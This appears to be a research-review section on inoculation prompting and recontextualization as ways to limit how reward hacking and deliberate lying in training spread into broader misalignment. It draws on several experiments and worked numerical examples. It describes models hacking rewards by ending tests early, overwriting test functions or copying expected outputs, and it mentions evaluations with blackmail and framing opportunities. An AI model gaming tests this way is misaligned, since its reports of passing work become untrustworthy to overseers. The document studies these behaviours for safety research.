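The independence assumption failed in a more realistic test. Using an ordinary preference dataset, the team tried to prevent one formatting habit at a time, such as bold text, emoji or tables. Every family of methods also reduced habits it had not targeted, probably because the model represents them partly as a single style. The team then tried to stop the same dataset from weakening the model's refusals of harmful requests. Inoculation prompting gave no consistent improvement, and they dropped it from that experiment.

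### Dividing the weight update

These studies do not measure how the weight update divides between the request's pathway and the rest of the network. Grant and colleagues come closest. For each evil answer, they took one training step with a request in the prompt, then removed the request and measured how the activations had changed. For 93% of the answers, the change at layers 20 and 24 pointed less towards evil than it did after an ordinary step. At layer 16, this was true for 67%.

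This is a removal test after a single step, and it suggests that the part of the update that reaches ordinary prompts points less toward evil. But the measure is again a cosine, so it doesn't capture the size of the change. It also can't show whether the rest of the update strengthened the model's response to the request. Tan and colleagues suggest that inoculation may resemble *gradient routing*, a method that masks gradients so that a trait collects in a chosen part of the network. If so, the trait would collect in the request's pathway, but this is still a conjecture.

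A researcher could isolate the request's part of the gradient by blocking backpropagation through the keys and values of the request's tokens, then subtracting the resulting gradient from the full one. They could then apply the request's part and the remainder to separate copies of the model, and test both copies with and without the request to see how much each part contributes to the conditional behaviour and to the general propensity. The split would be imperfect, because the queries at the answer tokens help the model attend both to the request and to everything else. The measurement would also have to continue through training, since the results with one request and with ten differ much more at the end than at the first step.

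## Reinforcement learning: when the prompt caused the behaviour being rewarded

In the Spanish experiment, GPT-4o wrote the training answers, and the sentence "You always speak in Spanish." only made them predictable. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers under the training prompt, so the prompt can cause a bad answer. Alex Mallen, a co-author of Wichers and colleagues' inoculation paper, has suggested that this difference affects what the update changes.

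Most of the evidence concerns *reward hacking*, in which a model earns the reward without doing the task, for example by ending a test script before it has checked anything.

### Mallen's hypothesis

Mallen wanted to explain why a general permission to hack seemed to inoculate well in Anthropic's reinforcement learning, while the supervised experiments needed prompts that described the particular hack. If a well-behaved model hacks under a prompt that invites hacking, the prompt is probably the cause. Rewarding the hack could then strengthen the existing link from the prompt to the hack, and the model would stop hacking once the prompt was removed.

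Mallen contrasted this with *recontextualization*, in which the developer samples answers under one prompt and trains on them under another. Typically the first prompt asks for good behaviour and the second permits or requests bad behaviour. On-policy training mostly rewards the hack that the inoculation prompt already makes most likely. Recontextualization may instead reward a hack that the model tends to find under the other prompt and that the inoculation prompt does not favour. There is then little existing link between prompt and hack to strengthen, so he expects more of the update to become a general propensity.

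A researcher who had worked on recontextualization asked how gradient descent could tell the two cases apart, since the update contains the answer's text but no record of the prompt that produced it. Mallen agreed that the backward pass, which computes the gradient, has no such record. The difference depends on whether the training prompt favours the sampled behaviour, which is more likely when the behaviour was sampled under that prompt. Mallen also expected B to spread in general rather than become tied to the prompt that produced it.

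An observation from outside reinforcement learning is consistent with this. Jose (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Inoculate Against Misalignment Generalization?*, trained on answers from another source and found only one prompt that eventually worked. That prompt borrowed heavily from the one used to generate the data.

### Two hacks and two prompts

Suppose a model can solve a coding problem honestly, end the tests early (hack A), or copy in the expected outputs (hack B). The honest solution has a softmax score of 3 under any prompt. A general pathway adds 0.3 to each hack's score, and an inoculation prompt about ending tests early adds another 2.7 to A but only 0.3 to B.

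When the model samples behaviour $k$ with advantage $\hat A$, the policy gradient pushes the score of each behaviour $j$ by

$$\hat A\,\big(\mathbb{1}[j=k] - p_j\big)$$

where $p_j$ is its probability under the *training* prompt, and the bracketed indicator is 1 for the sampled behaviour and 0 for the others. With an advantage of 1, the sampled behaviour's own score gets a push of $1-p_k$. As in the balanced two-layer network, assume that each pathway grows in proportion to its strength.

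| Prompt during the update | Rewarded hack | Its probability | Push on its score | Share of growth in the inoculation prompt's pathway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inoculation | A | 48% | 0.52 | 90% |
| Inoculation | B | 4% | 0.96 | 50% |
| Ordinary | A | 6% | 0.94 | 0% |
| Ordinary | B | 6% | 0.94 | 0% |

The table has no column for the prompt that produced the hack, because that prompt doesn't enter the update. If the ordinary prompt produces A, training on A under the inoculation prompt gives the same on-policy update as if the inoculation prompt had produced it. Importance sampling would make the update depend on the sampling prompt again, by weighting each answer by its probability under the training prompt divided by its probability under the sampling prompt. The weight is about 8 for A and 0.7 for B. The recontextualization researchers advised against using importance sampling.

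In a single step, the inoculation prompt's strong link to A takes nothing away from the general pathway. It helps by raising A's score quickly, so that training on the hack finishes before the general pathway has grown much. Suppose training continues until the rewarded hack has a probability of 99% under the inoculation prompt, with the other scores held fixed. A's score has to rise by 4.7 and B's by 7.7, because A starts out more likely and so has a smaller error. Because A also has a favoured pathway, the general pathway supplies only a tenth of its rise, compared with half of B's. The next table varies the size of the error and the favoured pathway separately.

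| Rise in score | General pathway's share | Rewarded hack without the inoculation prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 4.7 | 10% (hack A) | 9% |
| 7.7 | 10% | 12% |
| 4.7 | 50% | 40% |
| 7.7 | 50% (hack B) | 75% |

With these numbers, the share matters much more than the rise. But the shares differ only because of the two-layer assumption. Without it, only the smaller error would protect against A, so Mallen's hypothesis depends on language models behaving roughly like that network, at least in the relevant pathways.

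The model also hacks 52% of the time under the inoculation prompt, compared with 12% under the ordinary one, so it learns to hack faster with on-policy inoculation.

### Inoculation during reinforcement learning

The best-known result comes from *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), in which MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on real coding environments that it could hack. According to Dubiński and colleagues, the model became broadly misaligned after learning to hack, and inoculation reduced this misalignment by 75 to 90%. The inoculated runs used the same prompt for sampling and the update, but not for testing.

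MacDiarmid's team also tried an offline version: they rewrote finished episodes to include a prompt saying that hacking was okay, then fine-tuned the model on them. The misalignment persisted, especially in tests where the model acted as an agent. Mallen would predict this contrast, but the switch from reinforcement learning to supervised training could also explain it.

Hacking was harder to remove than the wider misalignment. Kohonen points out in *Vili Kohonen's Shortform* that the inoculated model still hacked almost 50% of the time when the test prompt told it not to. If training had mainly strengthened the link from the inoculation prompt to the hack, the model should have hacked much less once a prohibition replaced that prompt. Kohonen attributes the remaining hacking to the many features that programming environments share, which mean the hack can attach to many cues besides the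 prompt.

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B in a coding environment where it could hack the reward by overwriting the function that tested its solutions. They used GRPO, which samples several answers to each prompt and computes each answer's advantage by comparing its reward with the group's average. *Steering RL Training*, a longer account of the coding experiments, reports that the original model hacked or tried to hack 0.09% of the time. After 200 training steps without any protection against hacking, it hacked 79% of the time.

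The inoculation prompts ranged from a vague statement that the model's sole objective was to pass the tests to an explicit description of the loophole. Each was tested in three training runs. Protection was incomplete and varied widely. Once the prompt was removed, the model hacked little in some runs, but in others it had learned to hack almost fully. The prompt that combined the vague objective with the description of the loophole protected best but also reduced coding performance the most.

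The more explicit prompt worked best, which fits Mallen's condition because that prompt favours the particular hack that the reward then reinforces. Under the vague prompt, the model has to find the loophole largely by itself, and one of those runs never learned to hack. With three runs per prompt, though, the ranking is uncertain, and a smaller error would also produce the same order.

*Countdown-Code* (2026) tests reward hacking on arithmetic puzzles. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B hacked nearly 100% of the time when each training prompt ended with "If you do this without errors, the test will pass perfectly," and almost never without that sentence. The paper concludes that the behaviour depends on the prompt and is not deeply internalised. However, it doesn't report a run with an irrelevant sentence in the same place, so the models could have learned to treat the original sentence as an arbitrary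 trigger.

### Permission and cause

*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) helps to separate the effect of prompting a model to hack from the effect of telling it that hacking is acceptable. The experiments used GRPO to train Llama 3.3 70B on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, and the system prompt hinted at two ways to cheat. The inoculated runs added text such as "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". The hacking rate reached about 100% with or without this text. Models trained without it became more misaligned on tests that included opportunities for blackmail and for framing a colleague, while models trained with it scored about the same as models that had never learned to hack.

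The hints helped to cause the hacking in both kinds of run, but the misalignment still spread in one of them. So having something in the prompt cause the rewarded behaviour isn't enough to prevent the spread. The approval mattered too, perhaps because a model that hacks with permission has less reason to act like a dishonest character. Mallen's hypothesis could fit this result if the hints favour the hack but nothing in the ordinary prompt favours the dishonesty that the model associates with hacking.

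Jose and Stastny then tried to instil the approval through training instead of stating it in the prompt. They trained the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. Afterwards, the model described hacking favourably and approved of its own hacks. But after reinforcement learning without an inoculation prompt, it was more misaligned than the model not trained on the documents. Individual runs scored 0.37 to 0.55 on their combined measure of misalignment, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 without the documents.

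Their explanation is that the documents strengthened an existing association between hacking and misalignment instead of breaking it. Documents linking hacking to consequentialist ethics, a connection the model didn't already have, did steer what it learned. The two methods also differ in that a developer can remove a prompt after training, while a belief in the weights stays. If part of inoculation's benefit comes from credit going to a prompt that is later removed, the documents could not provide that part. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

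The amount of hacking practice probably doesn't explain the result. The model with the documents learned to hack sooner, but GRPO stops updating once every answer in a group earns the same reward. Each run therefore gets roughly the updates needed to go from rarely hacking to nearly always hacking, whether that happens early or late.

Not every replication found a benefit. Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute repeated the Anthropic work with open models. A prompt asking the model to hack gave the highest average rate of misalignment, but they agreed with a commenter that low rates and wide error bars make it hard to conclude much. According to *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, they used OLMo-3 and GPT-OSS models, so the choice of model may also matter. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* found a large difference between models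 after fine-tuning on examples of exploits. When asked to look for hacks, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of the new kinds of exploit. Without that request, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25%, and Qwen less than 5%.

### What recontextualization shows

*Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* (Azarbal and colleagues, 2025) counts against a strong form of the hypothesis, in which a hack trained under a prompt that didn't produce it always tends to become general. If that were true, recontextualization should do more harm than on-policy inoculation. Azarbal and colleagues sampled answers under prompts that discouraged misbehaviour and trained on them under prompts that permitted it. As Dubiński and colleagues describe it, this taught the models to resist misbehaving even when they had permission.

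The same study tested inoculation during reinforcement learning. According to Anthropic's summary, it can mitigate reward hacking, but Kohonen reads the results less favourably. He reports that the models still hacked at fairly high rates and discovered hacks sooner, while steering the sampling away from hacks gave the best results and often suppressed hacking completely. He cautions that the samples were small.

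These gains don't refute the weaker claim, because recontextualization changes both what the model samples and which prompt it is trained under. In the worked example, the model hacks 12% of the time under the ordinary prompt, and a prompt that discourages hacking would lower this further. Most of the rewarded answers would then be honest solutions, and training on them under a permissive prompt pushes the model towards honesty even when hacking is allowed. Even if each of the few remaining hacks generalised worse than an on-policy hack, the method could still produce a net improvement. A direct test would hold the number of rewarded hacks fixed and vary only how strongly the training prompt favours them.

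Mallen proposed combining the two methods by sampling under the ordinary prompt but rejecting any answer that is too unlikely under the inoculation prompt. In the worked example, a cut-off of 10% would keep A and reject B. This would preserve the lower rate of hacking seen under the ordinary prompt while removing the hacks that he expects to spread.

The recontextualization researcher raised another problem, which such a filter might not solve. A model that hacks despite being told not to may write reasoning like "I know I'm not supposed to do this ...", which a model with permission to hack has no reason to write. Training on the forbidden hack also rewards knowingly breaking a rule, even if the final code is identical. On this view, the sampling prompt can matter even though it isn't used to compute the gradient, because it leaves traces in the text.

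### Obvious lies, on-policy and off-policy

The closest test of the hypothesis so far uses supervised training. Dubiński and colleagues instructed GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B to give obviously incorrect answers to trivia questions and to respond truthfully to everything else. They then fine-tuned each model on its own incorrect answers and, separately, on the other model's, keeping the same instruction in the system prompt. Each dataset covered the same 6,000 questions.

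They tested for broad misalignment on unrelated questions. With the training prompt restored, 11.6% of GPT-4.1's answers were misaligned after on-policy training, compared with 21.6% after off-policy training. Two variants of the prompt, one asking for *obvious* answers and the other for *right* answers, produced no misalignment after on-policy training. The trigger left by on-policy training was therefore weaker and narrower than the off-policy triggers described earlier.

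This is only indirect evidence for Mallen's hypothesis. He predicts that off-policy training leaves a stronger *general* propensity, but inoculation suppressed misalignment without a system prompt in both cases, and the difference appeared under the training prompt. If on-policy training mainly strengthened the link from that prompt, you might even expect more misalignment there, although that link is to lying about trivia and the test measured something broader.

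A more direct explanation for the difference is that the model's own lies were already likely under the prompt, so the error was smaller and training on them changed the model less. Dubiński and colleagues built five datasets for DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-32B, ranging from on-policy to very off-policy, and found that misalignment under the cues rose with the loss of the training data, which supports this explanation. Isolating the effect of a favoured pathway would require off-policy lies that are as likely under the prompt as the model's own.

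On-policy training was not a reliable remedy. In a repeat of the experiment with a longer prompt, it substantially reduced DeepSeek-V3.1's misalignment when the cues were present, but not Qwen3-32B's.

They also tested the effect of reasoning, which reinforcement learning usually includes. DeepSeek-V3.1 learned from Qwen3-32B's lies in three versions, all off-policy.

| Training answers for DeepSeek-V3.1 | Misaligned answers under the training prompt |
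|---|---|
| Written without reasoning | 18.4% |
| Written after reasoning, with the reasoning removed | 6.3% |
| Written after reasoning, with the reasoning kept | 3.1% |

Dubiński and colleagues suggest that reasoning works as an extended inoculation prompt because it states an innocent motive, such as the user wanting a wrong answer. But most of the reduction occurred even when the training data contained no reasoning text. Those answers kept empty tags where the reasoning had been, and the team thinks this format may have had its own effect. The answers may also have differed because Qwen had reasoned before writing them. Keeping the reasoning text halved the remaining rate, and this result best supports their explanation. Qwen3-32B showed the same pattern more weakly.

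In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own reasoning, which can explicitly link the prompt to the hack. Rewarding the whole answer would then also reward the step from "the prompt allows this" to hacking. Gradient descent could then easily strengthen a pathway that makes hacking depend on the prompt, but these experiments did not examine the pathways.

### Looking for a behaviour in the gradient

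If rewarding a hack strengthens the link between a prompt and the hack, that should be visible in the gradients of the rewarded answers. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) shows that such measurements are difficult. It introduces BehaviorTrace, a set of tools for testing whether gradients can identify which sampled answers taught a model a behaviour.

Nautiyal gave Qwen2.5-1.5B a behaviour with a known cause by using a short round of supervised training to teach it to answer the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". Then, during the first 200 of 1,000 GRPO steps, about half of the answers were eligible for a bonus if they contained "QZXBT". In a closely matched earlier experiment, leaving out the rewarded answers lowered the rate of the behaviour by 15 to 35 percentage points, while leaving out the same number of other answers had no effect.

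The table gives results for three training runs with identical settings. The first two columns are cosines between the gradient of the "QZXBT" tokens in the model's answers and two targets, one from the same token where it occurs in real answers and the other from the token placed at the start of a reply. The last two columns measure how well whole-answer gradients identify the answers that contain the behaviour (0.5 is chance), after adjusting for how likely each answer was under the model.

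| Run | Token in real answers | Token at the start of a reply | Whole answer, by direction | Whole answer, by size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | −0.03 | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.30 | −0.11 | 0.63 | 0.74 |

The token-level direction appeared in all three runs, but the whole-answer direction did not. In the second run, sampling new answers from the same model lowered the whole-answer direction's score from 0.62 to 0.53, which is not clearly above chance. GRPO gives every token of an answer the same advantage, so the few tokens that carry a behaviour contribute little to the total. Gradient size can also be misleading, because GRPO makes large updates wherever rewards within a group differ, and the planted bonus created such differences.

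The second column is the most interesting for Mallen's hypothesis. The gradients for the same token have almost nothing in common when the context differs, so an update could plausibly strengthen a behaviour in one context without strengthening it in another. However, the experiment did not vary the prompt in the way the hypothesis requires, and a single made-up token is much simpler than a hack or a lie. Some alignment between gradients for the same token in similar answers is also expected.

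*Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* tests a penalty during reinforcement learning that keeps the model's predictions on the prompt's tokens close to the original model's. The penalty does not apply to the model's answers. Hacking stayed below 3% on three tasks where ordinary training produced rates of up to 100%. Learning to hack thus seems to depend on changing how the model represents the prompt, which is consistent with the earlier cache experiments. It remains unclear which part of the prompt matters, and whether a hack caused by an inoculation prompt would depend on the same changes.

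### How developers use these prompts

Anthropic uses inoculation prompting in production. MacDiarmid and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the company had started using it to train Claude. According to Africa and Holmes, Anthropic's 2026 risk reports describe its use in high-risk training settings for Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup against misaligned generalisation in Claude Mythos Preview. Jose and Stastny add that the technique is explicitly included in Claude's constitution, which describes Claude's intended character and is used in its training.

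Using inoculation as a backup fits the evidence better than relying on it to stop hacking. In the experiments by MacDiarmid's team and by Jose and Stastny, inoculation limited what else the models learned from hacking, but Wong and colleagues found that the hacking itself often survived. Kohonen argues that developers should therefore not use inoculation against reward hacking at all, and should instead steer the model away from hacks while it samples. Tying a hack to a prompt helps only if the cues that trigger it are rare after deployment, and a model that learned to hack on coding tasks will meet similar tasks constantly.
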